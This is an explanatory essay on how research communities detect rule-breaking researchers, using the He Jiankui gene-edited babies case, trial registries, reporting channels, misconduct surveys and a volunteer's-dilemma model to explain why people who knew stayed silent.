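# Registries and reporting channels for detecting rule-breaking researchers

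## How a research community can learn that a member is breaking its rules

Researchers who experiment on human beings must follow national law, their funders' conditions, their professions' codes, and standards that are not law but that nearly everyone in the field accepts. No police force patrols laboratories for violations, so a research community learns of one from the study's paperwork, from people who know about the study and tell someone, or from the researcher, who usually wants credit for the work in the end.

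How well a research community can detect rule-breaking became a public question after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. A few months later, Kofler (2019) pointed out in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that several scientists had known of the plan and kept quiet. The experiment was a case of heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that goes on to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. Companies that build AI now face a similar problem. Their counterparts to research registries and reporting channels are protected reporting by employees, incident reports (a company's notice to an authority that its system caused or nearly caused serious harm) and notices to governments about large training runs, the computations that produce AI models.

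### Broken norms, research misconduct and crime

Norm-breaking research violates a rule or widely agreed standard of a research community, whether or not it is illegal. Research misconduct is much narrower. The US Department of Health and Human Services rule *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines it as fabrication (making up data or results), falsification (manipulating the research, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research) or plagiarism. Honest error does not count. A finding requires evidence that the charge is more likely true than not, and that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so at least recklessly. The rule covers only work that federal health agencies fund or are asked to fund, so inventing a graph for a grant application to one of them counts. It leaves the ethical treatment of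 human subjects to other rules, so a reckless experiment on patients is not research misconduct if the scientist reports it truthfully.

The Office of Research Integrity's *Case Summary* reports that Daniel Andrade, a former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma, knowingly falsified or fabricated data in two applications to the National Institutes of Health. Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026) reports that the office, which oversees such cases for the Department of Health and Human Services, barred Andrade from federally funded research for three years except under supervision.

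An experiment at the University of Zurich broke norms without fitting that definition. To test how persuasive AI bots were, the researchers had them post 1,783 comments over four months in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The Decoder reports that users noticed nothing. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some bots posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers had not asked for anyone's consent, and they admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The experiment falls outside the US definition because that definition protects research results, and the invented biographies deceived the participants without misstating the results. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment legally and morally wrong, but the legal text he cited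 was the site's user agreement, a contract rather than a criminal statute.

In 2011 and 2012, the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini replaced three patients' windpipes with synthetic ones at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. The Svea Court of Appeal (2023) found that the operations were not consistent with science and proven experience, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for gross assault. All three patients had died by then, according to Reuters' *Italian surgeon convicted in Sweden over patient deaths*.

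These labels matter because they determine who can act against a researcher, and how. A court can imprison someone, while the Office of Research Integrity can restrict a scientist's access to federal research, but only for faked or stolen work within its remit. When a researcher breaks other norms, there may be nobody with the power to stop them. In Zurich, the university's ethics committee advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was "not legally binding", according to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The lead researcher later received a formal warning. When the forum's moderators asked the university to block publication, it said this was outside its purview.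 The researchers eventually decided themselves not to publish.

One act can fall under more than one label, and prosecutors sometimes have to use a law that fits the act poorly. *Human genome editing* (2021), a governance framework by an expert committee of the World Health Organization, recounts that a Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, a charge not based on any provision about genome editing.

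### What a study leaves behind, stage by stage

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a study on people, ideally before the first participant enrols. The WHO's International Clinical Trials Registry Platform (ICTRP) combines entries from national and regional registries.

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve a study on human beings before it begins. It is usually based at the researcher's own institution and has both medical and lay members.

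A reporting channel is a named recipient with a procedure for receiving, checking and passing on reports of wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who makes such a report.

Suppose a doctor wants to try a new treatment on patients. At first the plan exists only in conversations, emails and notebooks, seen by laboratory members and any colleagues the doctor asks for advice. Later it becomes a protocol, which sets out the study's aims, methods and risks. A few more people see the plan when the doctor seeks funding. A public funder's staff and reviewers read the application, and the faked data in the Andrade case appeared in such applications. Fewer people read the plan if the doctor uses a private funder, and the WHO committee warned that withholding public funds can push research into the private sector, where governments see less of it.

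The next check is the ethics committee. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the profession's main statement of research ethics, requires that the committee approve the protocol before the research begins and have the right to monitor and suspend the work. The review leaves a file and a dated approval. But members judge what the researcher submits, so they have little to judge if the researcher submits nothing or a milder version of the plan.

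The declaration also requires researchers to register a study publicly before they recruit anyone. The registry entry is the only early record of the study that outsiders can read. Some researchers register a trial only after it has begun, which is called retrospective registration, so the entry can't warn anyone beforehand. Registration also doesn't mean that a trial has been approved. NewsX's *UN demands a global database of human gene editing research* quotes the WHO committee's description of stem cell clinics that registered procedures to make them look like properly sanctioned trials.

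Recruitment produces advertisements, information sheets, signed consent forms and an enrolment log. Participants and their families now have some of these documents, though they know only what the team has told them. The Zurich experiment produced none of this evidence, because the participants did not know they were in it.

The procedure itself leaves the most records. A guideline from ICH, the international body that writes common standards for drug trials, lists dozens that a trial should keep, including shipping records for the product, medical records, notices of serious adverse events and reports of deviations from the protocol. The sponsor's monitors and auditors read these records, and government inspectors and the ethics committee may read them too. The main part of the guideline has applied in the European Union since July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's page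 *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Nurses, pharmacists and technicians also see the work directly. But the sponsor and the investigator hold the records, so outsiders cannot freely read them. The guideline is also for trials of medical products, and a social-science experiment may leave far fewer records.

When a researcher writes up a study, co-authors, editors and reviewers may notice a breach. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, journals should not accept reports of research that breaches its principles, and leading journals ask for proof of trial registration. A researcher can avoid journal checks by releasing results in a preprint, press release or conference talk. Once a paper is published, anyone can read it, including the volunteers who critique published work on sites such as PubPeer, but this scrutiny usually comes after the last participant has been treated.

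At each of these stages, more people learn of the work than at the one before, but there is less chance of preventing harm. Few people could stop an experiment at the planning stage, and they are often friends or advisers of the person they would have to report. Registration is the exception because it is both early and public, which partly explains why reformers keep proposing it.

### The four requirements of detection

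For a violation to come to light and lead to something, four things have to hold:

1. A trace of the violation exists.
2. Someone looks at the trace, or someone who knows speaks.
3. A recipient is able to receive the report.
4. The recipient acts.

Later sections test each mechanism against these four.

A missing record is hard to use for detecting rule-breaking. If a doctor never applies to an ethics committee, nothing in the committee's files shows that the doctor should have applied. Only someone who already knows about the study and looks for its approval would notice that it is missing.

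Routine inspections can detect rule-breaking. The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority registers the people and clinics that provide fertility treatment, so its inspectors know whom to visit without waiting for a tip. Where nobody inspects, detection depends on insiders, who have reason to fear retaliation, meaning harm done to them because they reported, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or exclusion from the field. The Zurich experiment came to light because the researchers themselves emailed the moderators afterwards, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*.

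People who know of rule-breaking may have someone to tell, but that person may be unable to act on the report. Scientists who had known of He Jiankui's plan often explained their silence by the absence of a global oversight body. Kofler replied that they could have gone to their deans, the National Institutes of Health or a scientific society, or written a blog post. Both points have some merit, since a dean can read a letter about an experiment abroad but may have no procedure for checking it and no authority to ask questions there. Even recipients who can investigate may not have to pursue every complaint. Under the HHS rule, a university must open an inquiry only if an allegation fits the definition of research misconduct, involves federal health funding, and is credible and specific enough to point to evidence. The university may pursue other complaints under its own policies.

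The recipient of an allegation then has to act on it. The Office of Research Integrity's *2025 ORI Annual Report* (2026) counts 446 allegations received in 2025, against 127 closed cases and 50 administrative closures, some of them left over from earlier years. The office published only two findings of misconduct that year. Many of the allegations presumably fall outside the definition of misconduct or lack evidence, so two out of 446 is not a failure rate. The drop from earlier years is more worrying. Retraction Watch's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) reports that the office usually publishes about ten findings a year and that two was the lowest number since at least 2006. It links the drop to questions about staff cuts and changes of leadership.

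Sometimes one body receives a report and another has to act on it. WHO experts proposed a channel for reporting concerns about genome editing, and the WHO's chief scientist explained that the organization could respond to an alert by demanding action from the country's authorities (Manila Bulletin, *WHO details steps to ensure human gene editing is safe, ethical*, 2021). Taking that action would still be up to the government. The WHO committee also noted that when a profession polices itself, those in charge may be lenient with violators out of solidarity or shared interest.

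Because all four conditions must hold, a moderate weakness in each can keep most violations from leading to action. If each held in eight cases out of ten, independently of the others, only about four violations in ten would lead to action (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). These numbers are invented, and the conditions are not independent in real cases, because people are probably more willing to speak when they have seen a recipient act.

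### When detection comes, and what it can do

Detection is most valuable before harm occurs, but that is also when the evidence is weakest, because a plan is not yet a violation and the researcher may drop it. Some plans do come to light early. In 2019 the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos for use in pregnancies, as He Jiankui had done, and that October the Russian health ministry said it would not approve the plans. This was an easy case because Rebrikov had told the press, so the ministry did not have to uncover the plans itself.

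Detecting a violation while a study is under way can still protect later participants. An ethics committee that learns of serious adverse events can suspend the study, provided the researcher or someone else reports them. After the work ends, the evidence is strongest, but the research community can do the least about the violation. More than a decade passed between Macchiarini's first operation and the appeal court's sentence. Late discovery can still help correct the scientific record, get care to the people harmed and keep the researcher from breaking the rules again.

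A mechanism can deter violations without detecting any. A prison sentence, for example, detects nothing by itself, and a registry that has never exposed anyone might still discourage researchers who fear the consequences of being caught. The WHO committee thought that the prospect of becoming an outcast among one's peers could be an important deterrent. This is plausible but hard to check, because an experiment that somebody decided not to run leaves almost no evidence. A mechanism might catch few offenders because it deters nearly everyone or because it misses nearly everyone.

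Fear of disgrace also does little to deter researchers who believe their actions are justified. The Zurich team wrote to the moderators that the topic's importance made the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

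## The gene-edited babies: who knew, what they did and how it came out

He Jiankui had been talking about his experiment for more than a year to scientists, business people and at least one Chinese politician when the public learned of it in November 2018. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed the people who knew or suspected what he was doing but took no part in the study. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies*, Cohen's 2019 investigation in *Science*, puts the list at about sixty names.

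The number is only a rough guide. Ferrell worked for He Jiankui and afterwards part-time for his wife, Cohen did not print the whole list, and the list includes both people who had read an email about a pregnancy and people who had guessed. But Cohen names about a dozen people in the circle, and several of them confirmed what they knew.

### From the ethics application to the births

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, with no experience of running clinical trials. He planned to use CRISPR, a cheap tool for changing DNA at a chosen spot, to disable a gene called CCR5 in embryos. HIV enters immune cells through the protein that this gene produces, so children without it might resist infection. The fathers in the study all had HIV, but simple ways to keep them from passing it on already existed, and the team used one, washing the sperm.

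On 7 March 2017, He Jiankui applied for approval to the ethics committee of the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital. The application bears seven signatures. After the story broke, the hospital said that the committee had never met about the project and that it suspected forgery. Investigators in Guangdong province also concluded that He had forged the ethical review.

However, Lin Zhitong, who headed the committee and had once been a director of He Jiankui's company, Direct Genomics, had defended the experiment before the hospital's denial. He told Marchione, the Associated Press reporter with exclusive access to the story, "We think this is ethical." According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, He Jiankui wrote in his manuscript that he constantly updated the committee's director. Lin may have backed the project without convening the committee,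 but outsiders can't tell because the investigators released no evidence.

The first consent meeting took place on 10 June 2017, with two couples. Eight couples eventually enrolled and one dropped out. The consent forms called the project "AIDS vaccine development".

He sounded cautious in public. At a small meeting in California five weeks before the ethics application, he called it extremely irresponsible to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. In July 2017, a month after the consent meeting, he warned an audience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that a single failure might kill the whole field, but he did not mention that his own trial had begun.

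He Jiankui's first attempt to start a pregnancy had failed by January 2018. In April he emailed several confidants that a woman was pregnant with edited embryos. She gave birth to twin girls in October (some early reports said November), and by late November a second woman was pregnant.

### What the people he told did

Some of the people who knew of He Jiankui's idea argued with him. The MIT biologist Rudolf Jaenisch heard of it before the pregnancies began and told him it was "nuts", according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019). He Jiankui kept detailed records of who supported him, and he told Jaenisch nothing more.

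Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician and gene-editing researcher, met He Jiankui in January or February 2018 (accounts differ). Porteus had helped write an influential 2017 report on genome editing for the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. He Jiankui told him that a hospital ethics committee had approved a study that would produce gene-edited babies. Porteus was angry, and by his own account spent more than half an hour explaining that the plan was wrong because it met no medical need and He Jiankui had not discussed it publicly. Porteus also urged him to talk to senior colleagues in China. Porteus heard nothing further and assumed that he had changed He Jiankui's mind. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus said in the Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018).

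William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford, spent many hours with He Jiankui in 2017 and 2018 and says he was trying to slow him down. It is less clear how much Hurlbut knew. Cohen writes that Hurlbut knew He Jiankui wanted to carry out the experiment. Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement* reports Hurlbut's statement that He Jiankui never told him he intended to create pregnancies. Hurlbut told the Associated Press that he suspected an implantation only after a visit in about late October 2018, around the time of the births. These statements can all be true if He Jiankui talked about his ambition but not his schedule. Neither Hurlbut nor Porteus realised at the start of 2018 that the trial was already running.

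Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, had no such uncertainty. Mello was a scientific adviser to Direct Genomics, though the embryo experiment was not a company project. In November 2017 He Jiankui raised the idea of using CRISPR to prevent parents from passing HIV to their children, and Mello put him in touch with a colleague who knew about HIV in children. In a later statement, Mello described these talks as "hypothetical and broad" and said he had no idea that He Jiankui meant to try it himself.

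In April 2018, Mello received an email headed "Success!" He replied that the experiment put the child's health at risk, that he could see no reason for it, and that he would "rather not be kept in the loop on this". The Associated Press, which obtained the emails through a public records request, reports that Mello remained an adviser for eight more months and attended a company meeting in China about a week before the news broke. Mello resigned on 6 December.

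Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui's postdoctoral research at Stanford, knew years before the births that He wanted to create gene-edited babies. Quake says he first discouraged the idea and then, when his former student ignored him, told him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory steps. But in April 2018 Quake replied to news of the pregnancy with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" and said he hoped the woman would carry to term. The Stanford Daily reports that Quake also received word of the birth.

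That autumn Ferrell and the lab asked Quake to help delay the announcement, and Quake urged He Jiankui to wait until he had published a paper. According to an insider quoted by MIT Technology Review, Quake suggested *Nature* and offered contacts there. Quake says he had no part in the research, and a Stanford inquiry agreed. Still, his advice was more about how to do the experiment properly than whether to do it, and He Jiankui, who believed he was making history, could easily have taken it as encouragement.

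Bill Efcavitch, another adviser to Direct Genomics, also received the April news. Efcavitch had warned He Jiankui about the danger to his career and doubted that any pregnancy would last. Efcavitch told Cohen that he secretly hoped the experiment would fail.

Two senior scientists were in the room on 10 June 2017 when the first couples discussed consent. One was Michael Deem of Rice University in Texas, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate. Before the scandal broke, Deem told the Associated Press that he was present when potential participants gave consent and that he "absolutely" thought they understood the risks. His lawyers later said that he had not met the parents of the edited children or anyone else whose embryos the team edited.

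Deem probably took part in the work. Marchione reported that Deem said he did, and an update to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a report by the news site STAT that the manuscript sent to *Nature* listed him as its final author. STAT also reported that he regularly received data from the trial, which his lawyers deny.

The other was Yu Jun, a genome scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and co-founder of the sequencing institute BGI. Yu says he did not know of any plan to implant edited embryos, because he and Deem were chatting about something else. A video that Cohen saw shows Yu and Deem across the table from the couples.

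A few people discussed business ventures with He Jiankui. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, learned in August 2017 that He Jiankui wanted investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism". Lombardi thought the technology was too crude for embryos and told him to deal with the ethics, but still found about half a dozen investment groups willing to listen. He Jiankui called off the meeting in January 2018. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, talked with He Jiankui in August 2018 about opening a clinic in China. Zhang first said he barely knew He Jiankui, then confirmed the talks when Cohen presented the details. Zhang says he had nothing to do with the babies.

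The organisers of an international summit on genome editing, due to open in Hong Kong on 27 November, were best placed to act. Greely (2021), in *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui’s CRISPR babies*, quotes one of them, the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge. About a month before the summit, several committee members heard rumours that He Jiankui was trying to make HIV-resistant children and that a local ethics committee had approved it. They thought it might be useful for him to hear the ethics and safety discussed, so they invited him to speak.

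Porteus was on that committee and had heard the plan directly months earlier. Another organiser, the Chinese stem cell scientist Pei Duanqing, may also have known. Two unnamed sources told Cohen that He Jiankui said he had informed Pei of the implanted embryos a few months before the summit, and that Pei criticised him strongly. Pei declined to comment.

### When an alarm could still have helped

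An alarm would have been most useful before April 2018. The team used eleven embryos in six attempts before achieving the twin pregnancy, and Porteus heard of the plan during those attempts. He had been misled about how far the trial had progressed, but a hospital-approved plan to create edited babies was reason enough to raise an alarm. By the time Mello, Quake and Efcavitch received the April emails, it was too late to prevent the twins' conception, but an alarm might have prevented the second woman's pregnancy, which was still at an early stage in late November.

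In *Making sense of it all*, an ethical analysis of the case, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue that those who kept quiet were to some degree complicit. They adopt an account of complicity in which failing to act can count as contributing to a wrong if acting would have prevented it. They think this condition is "almost certainly" met because the trial closed as soon as the news came out.

That seems too confident about some of the options people had. A worried letter from California to the Shenzhen hospital might have reached Lin, who thought the experiment ethical. Worldwide headlines closed the trial, so a call to a journalist would probably have worked, at least once an email had confirmed a pregnancy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complicity comes in degrees, and that most of the circle did not help run the study and do not seem to have shared its aims.

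They also say the circle had no way of knowing about the flawed consent process or the doubtful approval. But many in it knew that he was editing embryos and implanting them, and scientific bodies had been publicly warning for years that this was premature.

The supposed ethics approval made matters worse, because even a false approval could reassure people who had doubts. Porteus heard about it from He Jiankui, and the summit organisers heard about it as a rumour. Stanford University's *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* says that he told the university's researchers he had secured it. In the accounts that Cohen and the Associated Press gathered, nobody asked the hospital whether the approval was real. Other reasons for silence, such as confidentiality and fear for one's reputation, apply well beyond this case.

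### How a registry entry exposed the experiment

He Jiankui's experiment began to come to light because he wanted to publish in *Nature*, which requires trials to be registered. On 8 November 2018 he posted a description of his trial in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry, without telling Ferrell. Under the registry's rules he should have registered about a year and a half earlier, and the twins had already been born. His manuscript went to *Nature* around 19 November.

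Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, had meanwhile heard rumours on a trip to China that the Shenzhen lab was working on gene-edited babies. According to Quartz's *The Crispr baby news was carefully orchestrated PR*, he then searched Google for "He Jiankui" and "CCR5" and found the registry documents. The search was easy, but only for someone who already had the name and the gene to look for. Since rumours had reached him, somebody in China must have talked about the experiment.

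The documents described the team recruiting couples in order to edit embryos and transfer them to the women's wombs. Attached data showed genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. Regalado asked Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist, to review the documents, and Urnov concluded that the project aimed to produce a human with altered genes. He Jiankui would not comment when Regalado telephoned him on 25 November. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) came out that day in the United States, when it was about 8:15 a.m. on 26 November in Hong Kong. It could not confirm whether any child had been born.

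That answer came within three hours. The Associated Press had been preparing its own story with He Jiankui's cooperation, and had sent his manuscript in confidence to at least three senior American scientists for comment. As the news leaked and other reporters called He Jiankui, the Associated Press decided it could not keep its story exclusive and published it. He Jiankui then released five unfinished videos announcing the twins.

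Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* reports that the Chinese registry had rejected the trial. On 8 November, the day the entry went up, the registry told He Jiankui that the trial did not meet its requirements. At first this seems to contradict the fact that Regalado could read the entry more than two weeks later.

The registry probably displayed applications while it was still checking them. Bloomberg reports that the application was on the website from 8 November, that the registry updated it on 30 November, and that only successful applications go on to the WHO's platform. The entry was therefore public in China but would not have turned up in a search of the WHO's global database. By 28 November the researchers had still not answered the registry's questions about ethics review, consent, study design and funding. The registry then listed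 the trial as suspended or paused. It said it rejected the application because the applicants could not supply data on individual participants.

The registry's staff had noticed problems with the trial seventeen days before the public heard of it, but it was a reporter who recognized what the entry meant. The staff asked He Jiankui himself about the problems, and neither Caixin Global nor Bloomberg mentions any warning to the health authorities.

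Even without the exposure, the secret would not have lasted. He Jiankui had already emailed the news to Jennifer Doudna, the CRISPR pioneer and a summit organiser, on 22 November. She told the summit's chair and a staff member, and they spent the days before the story broke discussing how to handle it. The publicity plan was to announce the births a month or two after the summit, together with a published paper. Regalado's story brought the announcement forward by weeks and took control of it away from He Jiankui.

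### Was he a lone rogue?

Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui deliberately evaded supervision. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the findings, he forged the ethics papers and had healthy people take blood tests in place of the participants, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. Some hospital staff did not know what the research was, and he and Deem said this was to protect the participants' privacy. His university said it had been unaware of the project. The court convicted two collaborators along with him, so even by the official account he did not work entirely alone.

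George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was outside the circle and defended parts of the experiment, thinks He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". Church also believes that the Chinese government knew all along, because China has excellent surveillance and He Jiankui wasn't very secretive. That is weak evidence that any official with power over the trial knew. The evidence about one local official is slightly better. In a text message that Cohen obtained, He Jiankui wrote that he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to He Jiankui identify as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. Xie did not respond to questions.

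Both descriptions are partly right. Sixty people knew about the experiment, but that does not mean they decided to do it, and most of those who have spoken say they advised against it or urged caution. But the word "rogue" suggests that his peers could not have known, and many did. Most of the confidants Cohen names were foreign scientists and business contacts with no authority over a hospital in Shenzhen. If the official findings are accurate, he deceived the people who did have authority.

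Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, goes further than Church. In *Decoding the CRISPR-baby stories* (Hurlbut 2021), he observes that the history of gene editing is usually told as a heroic story with He Jiankui as the villain. Hurlbut told Cohen that the story of a rogue among responsible scientists is convenient for the field's leaders, who had failed to set clear enough limits. The 2017 National Academies report had said that trials of heritable genome editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. At dinner with the summit organisers on 26 November, He Jiankui insisted that he had met all of them.

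Members of the committee behind the report reject this. Richard Hynes of MIT said nothing in it gave He Jiankui any licence, and Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked whether a moratorium would have stopped him. It probably would not have, since Chinese guidelines from 2003 already ruled out implanting edited embryos and he went ahead anyway. A flat prohibition might have had more effect on the people he confided in. Quake could tell him to get the proper approvals only because legitimate approval seemed possible.

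## Why people who know of a violation stay silent

Surveys suggest that scientists often keep quiet about ordinary violations, so the silence of the sixty or so people who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing may be less unusual than it looks.

### How much observed misconduct goes unreported

In the 2000s, US universities sent the Office of Research Integrity only about 24 investigation reports a year, and the office wanted to know whether misconduct was that rare. In *Repairing research integrity* (2008), Titus, Wells and Rhoades asked scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health whether they had seen signs of research misconduct in their own departments over three years. Of the 2,212 who answered, from 605 institutions, 8.7% had observed or had direct evidence of at least one suspected case. Someone had reported about 58% of the incidents to officials, but no one had reported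 another 37%.

The respondents described 201 incidents, or about three per hundred researchers a year, according to the article's opening (reproduced in Coturnix's *An alarming picture of scientific misconduct in the USA*, 2008). *US research fraud poll sparks alarm* (Gill, 2008) gives a national estimate of 2,325 possible cases a year, of which people report 1,350. Silence would therefore hide roughly a thousand cases a year. Even more cases are reported but never lead to an investigation report, since 24 such reports is fewer than two for every hundred allegations. Universities presumably drop many of these allegations for good reasons, such as lack of evidence.

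Earlier surveys had similar results. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined surveys going back to the 1980s. Across twelve that asked about colleagues, about 14% of respondents knew of someone who had fabricated, falsified or altered data. In five studies that also asked what happened next, only about half of the cases had led to any action. The action was often milder than a report. In one small American survey, health education professors had confronted the person in 55.5% of the cases they knew of, but had told an institutional review board in only 12.1%.

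The most useful recent survey on the reasons for silence is a European one, *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (Horbach, Breit and colleagues, 2020). It analysed written answers from 194 researchers at eight universities who described a case they knew of. Professors said the case had been reported 67% of the time, but doctoral students and teaching assistants only 39%. The gap between permanent staff (59%) and temporary staff (31%) was about as wide, while men and women hardly differed. Junior researchers were more likely to talk the case over with colleagues, and less likely to tell a supervisor or confront the person. One doctoral student wrote that "there is no going against my boss". Some respondents feared for their careers, and others thought management would protect the culprit.

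Many researchers don't know whether they would report a colleague they suspected of misconduct. *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* surveyed about 240 recipients of a prestigious US fellowship, and 11.9% had first-hand knowledge of misconduct by colleagues. According to JD Supra's *Do you know what research misconduct is*, only 30.7% of the fellows said they would report another researcher they suspected, and nearly 60% were unsure.

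All these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Witnesses may also misjudge cases. In one survey that Fanelli reviewed, 24% of the incidents did not meet the US federal definition of misconduct. Several witnesses may describe the same incident, although Titus and colleagues avoided this by questioning one person per department. The surveys may overestimate the share of unreported cases, because a witness may not hear about a colleague's confidential report, or underestimate it, because people who kept quiet may be less willing to respond. Only about 5% of the staff at the eight European universities took part, and Horbach and colleagues warn against generalising from their percentages.

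People also hide embarrassing answers. On average, about 2% of scientists in Fanelli's surveys admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data. A large Dutch survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, used randomized response, in which chance partly determines each answer, so no single answer reveals what a person did. It estimated that 4.3% had committed fabrication alone over three years. The countries and periods differ, but the better protection probably explains some of the gap. Surveys that ask witnesses directly whether they spoke up may likewise overstate how many did.

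Most of these surveys cover faked or distorted research, often in the respondent's own workplace. They show that silence is common even when the witness is close by and the rule is clear, but they don't show how often a scientist in California would report a fertility experiment in Shenzhen.

### Why sixty silences are surprising

Suppose that each of the sixty people had a 5% chance of raising the alarm and decided independently. The chance that all of them stayed silent would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The assumed 5% reporting rate is low, since respondents to the 2008 survey had personally reported 24.4% of the cases, according to Fanelli's review. At that rate, the odds against all sixty staying silent would be nearly 20 million to one.

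So part of the calculation must be wrong for He Jiankui's circle. Each person's chance of speaking may have been much lower. It would have to be only a little over 1% for there to be a 50% chance that all sixty stayed silent. Sixty is also a high estimate, since it includes people who had only guessed.

Alternatively, the decisions may have been linked. Suppose a coin toss decides whether everyone or no one in the group believes a reassuring story, such as that an ethics committee has approved the trial. If they believe it, nobody speaks, and if they don't, each person has a 10% chance of speaking. Each person's average chance of speaking is still 5%, but the chance that nobody speaks is now just over 50%.

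He Jiankui created such links himself by telling several people about the same false approval and cutting off a critic. The people who kept hearing his news were therefore not a random sample of scientists.

### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. N people all want a report made. Each gains b if anyone reports, but whoever reports also loses c, which is smaller than b. Everyone would rather report than have no report made, but would prefer that someone else do it.

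In some equilibria of this game, one particular person reports and the others don't (Guha, 2020). A group can only count on such an outcome if it has some way of settling who will report. Otherwise, theorists usually look at the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone stays silent with the same probability q and nobody could do better by acting differently.

A person who reports gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 others also stay silent, so silence is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two options must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one. Setting them equal gives:

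q^(N−1) = c/b

Each person therefore stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody reports is:

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If reporting costs half of what each person gains from a report, so that c/b is one half, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
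| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 49% |

More witnesses make a report less likely, but the first few extra witnesses cause most of the drop, and the chance that everyone stays silent never rises above c/b. In a large group, what a witness loses by reporting (c) matters much more than the number of witnesses. Sixty witnesses would all stay silent about 10% of the time if c were a tenth of b, and about 90% of the time if it were nine tenths.

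*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance that nobody acts rises as the group grows, even when people can volunteer anonymously and only one volunteer is chosen to bear the burden.

The formula relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that all N people equally want the violation reported and have the same amount to lose by reporting it. Each person knows how many others know of the violation and decides once, without talking to them, and a single report is enough. In experiments, people volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts, although each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group.

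He Jiankui's circle fits the model badly because he confided in many of these people separately, and someone who thinks nobody else knows can't leave the reporting to others. In the model, such a person reports whenever b is greater than c. If they stay silent, either they expect reporting to harm them more than it is worth to them, or they don't want a report made. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit are a better fit because several of them had heard the rumour, but they could also talk to each other, which isn't possible in the model.

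### What held people back

Diffusion of responsibility is therefore at most part of the explanation. The people who knew have given other reasons for staying silent, some better than others.

Kofler mentions uncertainty about whether He Jiankui meant to do it. That is a fair excuse for people who had only heard him speculate, because scientists discuss many experiments they never carry out. Witnesses seem to report clear violations more readily than debatable ones. Horbach and colleagues' respondents said that 11 of 13 cases of fabrication had been reported, compared with 16 of 49 disputes over authorship. But uncertainty about his intentions cannot explain why people stayed silent after receiving an email in April 2018 saying that a woman was pregnant.

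Scientists also expect their correspondence to stay private. Chen and colleagues think this expectation is usually reasonable, but point out that the law does not generally protect it as it does confidentiality between doctor and patient. They argue that strong enough moral reasons can override the expectation. Most people would accept disclosing an email that proved research fraud, and Chen and colleagues think a pregnancy with edited embryos is at least as serious.

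Loyalty is harder to document. A mentor who reports a former student may end that student's career, and may have to explain what they themselves knew. He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford congratulated him on the pregnancy, as a mentor might, but this doesn't prove that loyalty kept the supervisor quiet. *Governing with public engagement* (Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to medicine, where professionals are often unwilling to testify against each other in malpractice cases.

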